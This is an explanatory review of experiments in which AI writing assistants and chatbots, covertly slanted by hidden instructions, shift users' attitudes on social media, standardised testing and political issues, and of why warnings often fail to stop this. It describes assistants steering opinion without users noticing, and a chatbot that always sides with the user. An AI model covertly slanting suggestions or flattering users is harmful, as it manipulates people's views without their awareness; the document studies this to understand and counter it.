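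The researchers reply that their design could also understate the influence of weaker slants. Participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, whereas people use commercial tools for years, and millions may use the same model. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* raises the same concern about models that improve people's posts before publication. But it is unclear whether small effects add up over time. Regular users might gradually absorb a slant, or they might learn to recognise it and stop reading the suggestions.

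There is some evidence that people accept ordinary models' wording of their views with little editing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political proposals, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned each view into a paragraph. Participants were asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. This suggests that few writers would correct a mild slant, but it can't establish how often the paragraphs were slanted, and some may have needed no editing.

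Another weakness is that the researchers didn't record participants' opinions before the experiment. They worried that people who had just stated an opinion would feel committed to it, so they asked at the very end whether participants had believed, before the discussion, that social media was good for society.

The main results don't depend on this answer, because they compare randomly assigned groups. But everything in the table on acceptance and awareness does, and the assistants shifted the answer by 14% of its standard deviation. Some people apparently remembered their old opinion as closer to the assistant's than it had been. A writer whom the assistant had persuaded might then appear in the table as someone who had agreed from the start, which would make agreement look more closely linked to acceptance than it was.

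The same figure could also mean that the groups differed a little at the start by chance, in which case part of the gap in the survey was there before anyone started writing. With around 500 people in each group, chance would only rarely produce a difference this large, so faulty memory is the likelier explanation. A survey before the task would have settled the question. It would also have shown whether the assistants converted opponents, won over the undecided, or kept supporters from drifting away.

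The researchers also did not ask participants for their opinions again a week or a month later. They thought the shift was probably short-lived and no greater than those caused by everyday advertising, but they did not test either assumption. After the experiment, they contacted participants to explain it and point them to a neutral list of arguments, and 1,469 people completed this debriefing.

The paper covers a single topic, but this limit has since become less serious. Waldron reports that the team saw the effect again with a different topic, and *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments, with 2,582 people, in which attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side.

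### Why the posts moved more than the attitudes

Part of the difference between the shift in the posts (d = 0.5) and the shift in attitudes (about d = 0.2) comes from the units. Measured in d, the posts shifted two and a half times as far as the attitudes. On a common scale from −1 to 1, the shifts are 0.29 and about 0.18, so the posts shifted only 1.6 times as far. The ratio is larger in d because d divides each shift by a standard deviation, which is smaller for the posts. A post's score is an average over several sentences, and such averages vary less from person to person than a single answer of yes, neutral or no.

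The remaining difference is not very surprising, because accepting a suggestion changes the post directly but not the writer's opinion. Sentences that people accepted whole made up 11.5% of the total. If these leaned as strongly as the complete sentences that the judges rated, and each replaced a typical sentence from the control group, they alone would shift the average post by roughly 0.1, a third of the observed change, even if nobody had changed their mind. The partly accepted sentences, which were twice as common, would add to this. The true contribution of accepted text is probably somewhat smaller, since people tended to accept what they agreed with and might have written something similar anyway. Accepted text may also not explain the whole change, as Bhat and colleagues found a link between the suggestions and what people typed themselves.

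The two measures also capture different things. Someone can sincerely write that social media helps people stay in touch while still thinking it does more harm than good. With the favourable assistant, such a person might write three sentences about friendship instead of one without changing their overall verdict. That verdict also rests on years of using social media, which five minutes of writing can't easily outweigh.

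The survey result is therefore more important than the change in the posts for judging whether beliefs shifted. The posts might have changed only because people let the assistant choose their examples, but this explanation fits much less easily with the change in their answers to a separate question.

### Latent persuasion and three possible routes

Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence latent persuasion. A language model produces some views more often than others, which makes those views easier to express, and people who use the model shift towards them. In ordinary persuasion, by contrast, somebody composes a message for an audience. The idea extends research on defaults, which has found that people tend to choose the option that requires the least effort. But anyone who looks at a form can see its defaults, whereas users and even developers may not know which opinions a model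 produces most often.

The term also covers accidental slant, which the experiment didn't test. The researchers chose the opinion and wrote instructions to enforce it, so the results are direct evidence about deliberate manipulation. An accidental slant plausibly works the same way, since participants couldn't see where the slant came from, but this is an inference.

How the assistants changed people's minds is less clear. The paper considers three routes, and they may well operate together.

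The most ordinary explanation is that the suggestions may have reminded people of benefits or harms they hadn't thought of, and people may have revised their opinions accordingly. The researchers doubt that this is the full explanation. They would expect arguments to convince people gradually, but the posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence and by a similar amount throughout. Posts in all three groups became more critical as they went on, so the assistants made posts more positive or more critical overall without changing that pattern.

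This argument is weaker than it looks. A post can be slanted from its first sentence because the writer accepted a suggestion there, whatever the writer believed at that point. When the text changed is therefore weak evidence of when the writer's opinion changed. The researchers also point out that most people didn't notice any influence, but people can learn something from a sentence and forget where they got it.

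Social pressure might also play a part. People often adjust their opinions to gain acceptance, and they sometimes treat computers as social partners. Participants' high ratings of the assistant's expertise fit this explanation. But the assistant had no name or personality, and participants' comments about it gave no sign that they felt obliged to agree with it.

The third possibility is that the suggestions changed people's behaviour, which then changed their opinions. A suggestion interrupts the writer's train of thought and makes them evaluate somebody else's point instead. If they accept it, they have argued for that side in what looks like a public post. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a firm attitude work out what they think partly by observing their own behaviour. Someone who has just written four sentences praising social media may therefore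 conclude that they like it.

In support of this route, Jakesch and colleagues note that the assistants strongly influenced people who often accepted suggestions. But people who already agreed with the suggestions accepted more of them, so this pattern would appear even if accepting a suggestion changed no one's opinion. To separate the routes, an experiment would have to let people read the same arguments without writing, or have them write without being given the arguments.

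The answer matters for anyone designing a limit on suggestions. If suggestions influence writers through the information they contain, a tool could offer arguments from both sides without changing its interface. If the influence comes from the writer's behaviour, it also depends on when a suggestion appears, where it sits on the screen and how much effort it takes to accept, even when its content stays the same.

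## How suggestions reach text that writers type themselves

The 2023 experiment logged every keystroke, but not what writers were thinking when they paused. To find out, Bhat and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that experiment, had 19 people from the US and UK write a similar post about social media, with an assistant that was either favourable or critical. Straight afterwards, they interviewed each person while replaying the session, including the suggestions that had appeared. The interviewer paused the replay at moments such as the arrival of a suggestion and asked what the writer had been thinking and planning to write.

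The researchers found a process they call "reactive writing," in which writers read a suggestion, decide whether they agree with it, and only then look for something of their own to add. In older accounts of composition, writers judge only after they have searched their memory for ideas and put them into words.

### One writer's session

Bhat and colleagues divide reactive writing into three steps: attention capture, agreement-governed inclusion and post-hoc personalisation. One participant, P7, went through all three.

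P7 planned to write about how social media helps people with particular interests, such as a hobby or a philosophical debate. When suggestions began to appear in grey text, P7's attention moved from the plan to the suggestions. P7 didn't seem to mind, because they were close to what P7 had in mind. Others minded, including P6, a trained writer, who complained of reading when they wanted to be thinking and tried to type fast enough to keep the suggestions away.

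P7 then had to decide what to include, and accepted sentences P7 wouldn't have written as long as they didn't contradict anything P7 wanted to say. Other participants accepted suggestions because the prose was polished, or because judging a sentence took less effort than composing one. After a few sentences, some trusted the assistant enough to press Tab before they had finished reading a suggestion.

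Finally, P7 adapted the text by deleting "overall" from a sentence calling social media good for society, since they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. They had also accepted a generic sentence about connecting people around the world and felt they now had to explain why they believed it, so they added their own experience. P7 typed that explanation, so a log would record it as P7's writing, but it supports a claim the assistant supplied. When the interviewer asked whether the assistant had influenced the essay, P7 didn't think so, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

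P7 may have been partly right. They had planned to write about connecting with people before any suggestion appeared, so they might have included much of the same experience anyway. The assistant's influence is easier to see with P15, who planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but had the critical assistant. It suggested points about fake news, mental health and harassment, which P15 had not planned to mention. P15 accepted them because they "weren't wrong", and reworded them to avoid copying.

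### Why agreeing with every sentence isn't enough

P15 didn't accept anything they thought was false, but a post can be one-sided even when the writer has honestly checked every sentence. Suppose a writer believes five good things and five bad things about social media and has room for four. An assistant that suggests only the bad ones can fill the post with sentences the writer agrees with.

Writers can therefore choose among suggestions without controlling which ideas the suggestions include. They can reject any sentence on the screen, but to correct the imbalance they would have to think of the five missing points themselves, and the suggestions interrupt that thinking. Bhat and colleagues compare the effect to agenda-setting, a term from media research for the way news coverage influences which issues people consider important, whatever they conclude about them.

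Writers who reject a suggestion may still write about its subject. P5 was more critical of social media than the assistant, and its favourable suggestions made P5 want to argue against them. P12 rejected a suggestion and then wrote critically about the same topic to push back. In both cases, the assistant supplied the topic and the writer took the opposite side. Researchers who measured only stance would miss this influence or even count it as resistance.

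Suggestions probably have less influence on writers who already know what they want to say. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, suggestions gave people ideas they hadn't reached alone, but people who knew what to write next ignored them. The influence can also be welcome. Roemmele (2021), in *Inspiration through Observation*, had people turn lists of words into sentences, sometimes while looking at a model's attempts. Judges found the sentences more promising as the start of a story when the writers had seen the model's examples, especially when the writers had drawn more content from them.

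Nineteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is. Watching a replay helps people remember, but they may still invent reasons for what they did. The interview guide also included a question about whether a suggestion had inspired the sentence after it, which could have encouraged people to see a connection.

### Twenty topics in 1,291 sessions

Bhat and colleagues went back to the logs of the 2023 experiment to look for the same pattern on a larger scale. After removing damaged records and sessions of unusual length, they had 829 sessions with an assistant and 462 without.

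The logs give some support to the idea of attention capture, which would help explain why writing with the assistant took only about 7.5% less time even though about 31% of the text came from it. Suggestions were on the screen for 109 to 112 seconds of the average session. The researchers calculated that the control group's pauses would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds, so people with an assistant spent roughly 40 seconds longer in such pauses. They presumably spent much of that time reading and judging the suggestions, although some of it must have gone on pressing Tab once for every accepted word.

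Ideas are harder to measure than time, so the researchers measured topics instead. They had GPT-3.5 propose up to three topics for each sentence in 30% of the text, including both posts and suggestions. This produced several thousand topics, which a clustering program sorted into 40 groups by similarity. Two researchers then merged and split the groups by hand until they had 20, for example by combining anxiety and depression into "mental health".

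A second model, GPT-4o, then labelled the text with the 20 topics. For people with an assistant, it labelled each burst of writing between two pauses and each suggestion that followed a pause, splitting passages that covered more than one topic. For the control group, it labelled sentences. The researchers dropped passages that fitted no topic, most of which were unfinished or made general statements such as "social media is good for society". They checked samples of the labels for plausibility but don't report how often a human reader would have chosen the same ones. The topics are also broad, so "Support groups help people with depression" and "Instagram makes depression worse" would both count as mental health.

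With these labels, Bhat and colleagues could compare how often people saw suggestions on a topic with how much they wrote about it:

| | All text in the post | Text the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion seen on it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds ratio for writing about a topic after seeing any suggestion on it | 3.97 | 1.65 |

Posts contained 4.43 more words about a topic for each suggestion on it. Writers typed 1.95 of these words themselves and accepted the rest from the suggestions. If a topic appeared in 20% of posts written without suggestions about it, an odds ratio of 3.97 would mean that it appeared in about 50% of posts written with them, and an odds ratio of 1.65 would mean that 29% of writers who received them typed something about it themselves.

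The topic of addiction and distraction is a typical case. It was the subject of 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' posts. Words that users typed themselves on the topic made up 7.5% of their text.

### Whether the topic or the suggestion came first

These figures show that suggestions and typed text are correlated, but not that the suggestions caused writers to type what they did. The model wrote each suggestion to continue the writer's words, so someone who has typed two sentences about bullying at school will probably see a suggestion about bullying at the next pause, and may well have been about to write a third sentence about it anyway. Bhat and colleagues also totalled words and suggestions over the whole session, so even the two sentences typed before the suggestion appeared would count towards the 1.95 words.

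The hidden instructions in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* specified which side the suggestions should take but not their subject, so the writer's own words could still influence the subject. The writer's words also partly determined the side, since suggestions that finished a sentence the writer had begun took the intended side less often. If they could weaken an explicit instruction about the side, they probably had a much larger effect on the subject, which the instructions didn't specify.

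Two other things could inflate the figures. First, most people think of certain topics, such as friends and family, when asked about social media, so those topics would be common in both the suggestions and the posts even if no writer read the suggestions. Second, people who write for longer write more words on most topics and also see more suggestions, because they pause more often.

The statistics are also less certain than they look. Each writer appears in the word analysis about 20 times, once per topic, and the model treats these as separate observations. The confidence interval reported for the figure of 1.95 (1.79 to 2.11) doesn't match the reported test statistic, though both put the figure well above zero.

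Most of these problems make 1.95 too high as an estimate of what a suggestion causes, but one lowers the estimate. A writer who accepts a suggested sentence about addiction no longer needs to type one, so accepted text can replace typed text on the same topic. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

### What the control group adds

The comparison between groups is much stronger evidence, because the original researchers assigned the assistants at random. Compared with the control group, people with the favourable assistant devoted more of their posts to global connections and to friends and family, while people with the critical one devoted more to addiction, bullying and loneliness. The writers' earlier plans can't explain these differences, so the assistants must have changed what people wrote about.

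Data cleaning weakens this evidence a little because it removed about 17% of the people with an assistant but only 9% of the control group, so the remaining groups may no longer be quite alike. Such a difference seems unlikely to explain a pattern that follows the suggestions so closely.

A bigger limitation is that this comparison covers whole posts, including accepted suggestions. It also can't separate topic from stance. A writer whom the assistant has made more critical of social media will naturally write more about addiction, even if no suggestion mentioned it.

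Bhat and colleagues fitted one line through all 40 combinations of topic and assistant, so their result includes the effects of each topic's general popularity and of writers' earlier plans. They could get closer to an answer with the same data. For each topic, they could subtract the amount people typed with the critical assistant from the amount people typed with the favourable one, and check whether this difference grows with the difference in suggestions. That would remove the effect of popularity and most of the effect of earlier plans.

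Typed text is hard to compare across groups because the text that people type alongside an assistant is what remains after they have accepted some of its sentences. Looking only at the quarter of writers who accepted nothing doesn't solve this, since they selected themselves and probably disagreed with the assistant more than most. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that in later experiments attitudes shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, but the same caution applies because these people also selected themselves.

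### Two experiments with different designs

An earlier experiment found no effect on typed text. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had 38 experienced writers produce 300 argumentative essays, a third without help and the rest with one of two OpenAI models. The model wrote about a third of the text in the assisted essays. Essays written with one of the models were more alike, but the researchers traced this to the text the model had contributed. The phrases people typed themselves were no more repetitive than those in the unassisted essays.

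This is a real reason for doubt, but it conflicts with Bhat and colleagues' findings less than it appears to. Padmakumar and He measured how similar different people's essays were, not whether each person's typing followed the suggestions that person had seen. If a model's suggestions lead one writer towards sport and another towards music, they influence both writers without making their essays more similar. The researchers also hadn't slanted either model towards one side. They note that they couldn't directly compare how similar typed arguments were with and without a model, because typed arguments are only part of an assisted essay's content.

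The timing also differed, because their suggestions appeared only when the writer pressed a key. The instructions required at least five requests per essay, but writers could still finish a thought before they looked. If Bhat and colleagues are right about attention capture, this timing should reduce the suggestions' influence on text that writers type themselves, so both results may be correct. But the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to timing alone.

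In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) fixed the suggestions in advance so that they could not follow the writer. Their 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and did two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion beside the editor and one without. Everyone who got help on a task saw the same suggestion. The researchers measured how closely each text resembled the suggestion for its task, including texts by people who had never seen it. The scores for those people's texts show how much resemblance to expect just because everyone was writing about the same story.

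Seeing the suggestion led writers to produce texts slightly more like it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in vocabulary rose from 0.093 to 0.108, and the match in positive or negative tone rose from 0.040 to 0.092. Similarity of meaning also rose, but chance could explain that increase. The effects came mainly from the task in which the suggestion was a complete answer. When the suggestion was a bullet-point outline, only the match in tone clearly increased.

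In this experiment, the influence can only have gone from the suggestion to the writer. The experiment is small, though, and Welzel and Vincent present their tests as exploratory. They also scored whole texts, so the scores include copied phrases as well as what people wrote in their own words. The result supports the direction of the effect that Bhat and colleagues propose, but gives little evidence about its size in text that people type themselves.

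### How to settle it

The most direct test would modify the 2023 software to randomly show or withhold the suggestion it generates at each pause, and log it either way. The withheld suggestions would follow the writer's text as closely as the visible ones, so they would provide a baseline for how much people write about a predicted topic without seeing the suggestion. Any additional typing about the topic after visible suggestions would be the effect of seeing them.

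The software should also disable the Tab key for some writers, so that they can read suggestions but not accept them. Otherwise, accepted suggestions would replace sentences that writers would have typed themselves, and the experiment would understate how much suggestions influence what people type.

Separating topic from stance would require varying the topic at random while keeping the stance the same. Researchers could randomly assign writers to assistants that all criticise social media but focus on different problems, such as addiction, privacy or false information. Netflix has run a similar experiment on recommendations, described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025). The company divided users into eight groups of about a million and showed each group more of one category, such as films rather than series, for five weeks.

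Poddar and colleagues came close to this design with their hobbies, work and hospitality assistants. Their results and the interviews make it likely that suggestions affect what people type themselves, but the size of that effect is still unknown.

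## Biased autocomplete compared with a list of arguments and with warnings

The 2023 experiment found that people's survey answers moved towards the side their assistant had argued for. It couldn't show whether the arguments themselves were responsible or whether writing with the assistant added something. Four of its five researchers and two colleagues then ran two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, to compare these possibilities and test whether a warning would help. They reported the results in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024). Science Advances published the final version in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

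### Standardised tests and four political questions

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education. A control group wrote alone. Another group received inline suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the suggestions were about 24 words long and that writers pressed Tab to accept them. The remaining participants had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments for testing before writing.

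Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to make its purpose harder to guess. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". The answers of people who had used autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the position the AI was biased toward than those of the control group.

A shift of 0.45 points would be about 11% of the length of this scale, similar to the 9% shift in the 2023 experiment, which used a different topic and an older model. If the three groups were about equal in size and the answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, which would be ordinary for a five-point scale, Cohen's d would be just under 0.4 and the margin of error about 0.15 points either way.

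In the second experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now used GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

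This time the researchers asked for people's opinions weeks before the writing task. The gap made people less likely to feel committed to their earlier answers, which had been the worry in 2023, and their answers recorded each person's initial opinion without relying on memory. Attitudes then moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group, so writing about the topic or answering the same question twice can't explain the shift.

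Few participants noticed the slant or its influence on them. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. As in 2023, a single question covered both "reasonable" and "balanced", so the true share who missed the slant could be lower.

### Autocomplete against the list

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than autocomplete. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* quotes Choi Kiyeong, a former professor of electrical engineering at Seoul National University. He was not surprised that AI can influence people, since eloquent speakers persuade them so easily, but he found it interesting that real-time suggestions influenced people more than text read in advance.

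The arguments alone could account for nearly all of autocomplete's effect if the list had moved people by 0.4 points, but only a small part of it if the list had moved them by 0.1. With around 500 people in each group, a gap between the list and autocomplete would need to be about 0.15 points to stand out from chance. So the list probably moved people by no more than about 0.3 points, or two-thirds of autocomplete's effect, and it may have moved them much less.

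Even a large gap wouldn't prove that writing with the assistant persuades people in a way that reading doesn't, because the list and the suggestions differed in several other ways. People read the list once, before they began writing, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. The last suggestion may have appeared only a minute or two before the survey, and people recall arguments more easily when they have just read them.

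The autocomplete group may also have read more than the list group. In the 2023 sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, suggestions were on the screen for nearly half the time. If sessions in the new experiment were similar, few people would have spent as long reading a list. Suggestions are also more relevant to what the person is writing. Someone who has just mentioned university admissions will probably see an argument about admissions, whereas everyone who gets the list reads the same points in the same order.

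An assistant with the Tab key disabled, so that writers see suggestions but can't insert them with a keystroke, would be a fairer comparison here too. Its suggestions would match ordinary autocomplete in timing, amount and relevance, so any remaining difference would have to come from accepting text. Researchers could test timing separately by leaving the list on the screen while people write.

### Three versions of the claim about cause

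Williams-Ceci and colleagues changed their account of what the list comparison proves. In the 2024 preprint, they wrote that the AI's influence was "not fully explained by the additional information provided by the suggestions". The comparison supports this cautious claim as long as the list gave people roughly the same information as the suggestions.

By 2025 the researchers had retitled the preprint and made a stronger claim in its abstract, which now attributed the influence partly to the assistant "leading people to incorporate biased viewpoints into their own writing". The experiment can't establish that cause. Autocomplete had a larger effect than the list of arguments, but the researchers didn't separately vary whether biased viewpoints ended up in people's essays, so the extra effect could equally have come from the timing or number of suggestions.

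The published abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, drops this claim. In it, the researchers conclude only that the suggestions' effect wasn't due entirely to making biased information easier to bring to mind. The 2025 abstract compared the assistant with "its suggestions" presented as static text, but the published one compares it with "similar suggestions". This change implies that the two groups didn't read exactly the same text.

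The published version is more reliable, but the stronger claim still circulates. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to pinpoint a mechanism, but also that "we know" the shift had something to do with people writing in more biased ways. She based this on older psychological research on how behaviour changes attitudes, which has produced several competing theories of self-persuasion. That research may well be right about autocomplete too, but then it supports the claim, rather than the comparison with the list of arguments doing so.

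### The people who accepted nothing

About 30% of the participants with autocomplete in the first experiment accepted no suggestions. If they also changed their minds, limiting how much AI text enters a draft would do little to protect the writer's opinion.

Some descriptions of this result leave unclear whether people who accepted no suggestions changed their views. Science News reports that people with the biased AI, "including those who did not accept any of the AI's suggestions", moved almost half a point. This could mean that those who accepted nothing moved that much themselves, or only that the average included them. If the 70% who accepted something moved by 0.64 points and the other 30% didn't move at all, the average shift would still be 0.45. Dolan states explicitly that the shift occurred even among those who accepted nothing, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t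 just change how you write* also reports that they ended up closer to the AI's position.

Even if that is correct, the people who accepted no suggestions were a self-selected group. The control group contains the same kinds of people, but nobody can tell which of them would have accepted none.

This could bias the result in either direction. In 2023, writers accepted less of the assistant's text when it opposed their view. If the same happened here, the people who accepted nothing were more sceptical of testing to begin with than the control group, and comparing the two would understate how much the first group's views changed. But people who already favoured testing and had their own arguments for it might also have accepted nothing, because they didn't need the suggestions. If there were many of them, the group that accepted nothing would have scored higher than the control group even if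 no one's views had changed.

The second experiment allows a better check because it recorded opinions in advance. Researchers could match each person who accepted no suggestions with people in the control group who had given the same answer on the same topic weeks earlier. This would control for starting opinion but not for how easily people change their minds, and those who reject every suggestion may be unusually stubborn.

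Williams-Ceci concludes that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". But writers who accept no suggestions can still take up the topic of one they rejected, as P12 did in the interviews, or put its argument in their own words. A real shift among writers who accepted no suggestions would show that acceptance isn't necessary for influence. To show that reading is sufficient, the researchers would also need to have checked that these writers' essays contained no more of the AI's arguments than the control group's did.

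### Two warnings that didn't help

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight after they finished. Neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because similar interventions have worked against misinformation.

The failure of the later notice is awkward for research ethics because psychologists who mislead participants normally rely on a debriefing, in which they explain the deception, to undo any harm. If telling people about the bias doesn't reverse the shift, some may leave such experiments with an opinion the researchers gave them. The 2023 debriefing also pointed participants to a neutral list of arguments, which might work better than an explanation alone, but nobody measured their attitudes afterwards.

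The result also makes it less likely that participants were only trying to please the researchers. Someone who wanted to make a good impression after learning that the assistant was biased would presumably try to show that it hadn't fooled them, but participants' answers still moved towards the assistant's side.

The finding that neither notice reduced the shift doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Suppose the researchers divided the 1,097 participants evenly among a control group and three groups with the assistant (no notice, a warning before, a debriefing after), and that participants' answers typically differed by about one point from what their earlier opinions predicted. The estimated effect of each notice would then be uncertain by about 0.17 points either way. The experiment would have had about a three-in-four chance of detecting a notice that halved a shift of 0.45 points, but only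 about a one-in-four chance of detecting one that cut it by a quarter. So the data are decent evidence against a large benefit but weak evidence against a small one. In an interview, Williams-Ceci first said that the notices made no "dent" in the shift and later, more carefully, that they didn't "reliably" reduce it.

### Why warnings work better against some chatbots

Other researchers have tested warnings on chatbots, where people talk with the AI instead of writing alongside it. Some of these warnings worked well.

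Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). In two experiments, Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans discuss housing or another political question with a chatbot that tried to change their view (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026). DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT correct an economic misconception held by each of 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2026). Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a conflict in their own lives, and the chatbot always took their side (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026).

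| Experiment | What the warning told people | Change in the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The content is AI-generated | None of any practical size |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | Cut by about half |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be "prompted" to persuade and may stress one side | Cut by 48% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party | Cut by 23% or 28%, depending on the version |
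| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong | No reliable change |

The 48% is probably less certain than Orchinik and Rand's 95% confidence interval of 37% to 60% suggests. Without the warning, the average shift was 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning removed about 2 of those points, or roughly a quarter. This calculation and theirs weight the topics differently, so the percentage depends on the method.

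Ibrahim and colleagues' result is the closest to the autocomplete result, but it is weaker evidence than their title suggests. They argue that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot without changing its influence. The label in the table lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by d = 0.11 and people's belief that they had been in the right by d = 0.08. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The researchers had also decided in advance to count an effect as absent only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15. The interval for the second effect reached 0.19, so by that rule they cannot conclude that the label had no effect on this belief.

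That leaves a real contrast between autocomplete and the chatbots that argued about politics, which the wording of the warnings might explain. Telling people only that they were dealing with an AI did nothing, probably because at least 98% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants already knew this without a label. (The EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make this disclosure since August 2026.) The two warnings that roughly halved persuasion told people that the AI might be trying to persuade them. Adding which side it would take made little difference in Orchinik and Rand's experiment, so mentioning the intent to persuade may be what matters.

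Descriptions of the autocomplete warning differ. Scientific American quotes Naaman as saying that the team told people to be careful because the AI "is going to be (or was) biased". Science News compares the notice to ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes. Either message is easier to dismiss than a statement that somebody has instructed the assistant to change your mind. A bias can sound accidental, and a writer who finds each suggestion sensible has no particular reason to think the warning applies to it.

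The effect of a warning may depend as much on the task as on the warning's wording. People who talk to a chatbot can argue with it, and warnings seem to encourage them to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported more counterarguing when they knew the chatbot's aim, and people who saw DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning wrote more, and more argumentatively. Someone writing an essay with autocomplete has no one to argue with. They can ignore a suggestion, but working out what is wrong with it would interrupt their writing, and another suggestion appears the next time they pause.

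These explanations lead to different remedies. If the wording is the problem, a tool could disclose who set its slant and why. If the task is the problem, better wording won't help much, and the tool would have to change when or how it offers text. One experiment could test both explanations by giving the same warning to people who chat with an assistant and people who write with it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside each biased suggestion as it appears. A permanent banner above the chat wasn't enough in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, though a banner is easier to ignore than a note attached to a particular sentence.

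Warnings can also do harm when the AI is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot explained the consensus among economists, and people who had seen the warning kept more of their misconceptions. Park Hanwoo, a professor of media and communication at Yeungnam University, told the Science and Media Center of Korea that warnings and explanations after the fact aren't enough on their own, and that developers should deal with distortion when they design a service, The Asia Business Daily reported. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the idea began with him. None of these experiments tested that habit, but it would at least give writers a view of their own to compare with the suggestions.

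### How long the shift lasts

Both autocomplete experiments measured attitudes shortly after the writing task. The earlier survey in the second experiment recorded people's starting attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the shift lasted. Some of the shift may last only while the suggested arguments are fresh in people's minds.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier projects in which the effects of talking to a chatbot persisted for weeks, so a short exchange with an AI can have lasting effects. But a chatbot that argues with someone can respond to that person's particular reasons, and people know they have been in an argument. Autocomplete offers fragments that most people don't remember being influenced by. It is hard to predict whether this makes autocomplete's effect fade sooner or last longer, since people are unlikely to reconsider an opinion if they don't know it has changed.

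The answer affects how worried people should be about elections. Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That many votes could decide a close race, but a shift in a survey would have to last until polling day and be large enough to change a vote. How many people switched sides on an issue can't be determined from an average shift of half a point. If people use a slanted assistant every day, though, the effect of any single session may not need to last.

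Independent evidence is also scarce. Four researchers worked on both the 2023 experiment and these two, and no other team appears to have repeated the attitude measurements with inline suggestions, either straight after writing or later. The closest thing to a null result concerns what people write. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a German-language peer-review exercise in which students with an AI assistant showed no gender bias in their texts, but the assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on. It also cites Baumler and Daumé III, who found that stories stayed stereotypical even when the model offered single words that went against the stereotype. A single word may be too little to change a story, so one-word and 24-word suggestions may not work alike.

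A delayed follow-up would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could ask the same question again after a week and after two months, in a survey with no visible connection to the essay. To avoid leaving participants misinformed for that long, they could debrief everyone on the day of the essay. An immediate debriefing didn't reduce the shift, so they could still learn whether it lasts.

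## What writing does to opinion without any AI

People who write arguments for one side of a question tend to move towards that side, even when nobody else is trying to persuade them. Psychologists call this self-persuasion. Williams-Ceci drew on this research to explain why biased autocomplete shifts opinions. If she is right, an assistant could change people's minds by making their writing more one-sided, and part of its effect would come from the act of writing itself.

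Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran by far the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and had most of them argue for a policy that students generally opposed. They also tested whether it matters that people know they can refuse. Writing suggestions seem harmless mainly because people know they can refuse them.

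### Five minutes of arguing for higher fees

At nearly all the laboratories, the policy was a rise in tuition fees. One used harder exams, and another classes at six in the morning. At least a week earlier, most of the students had answered a survey about student life that asked whether their university should adopt the policy. Their answers averaged about 1.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

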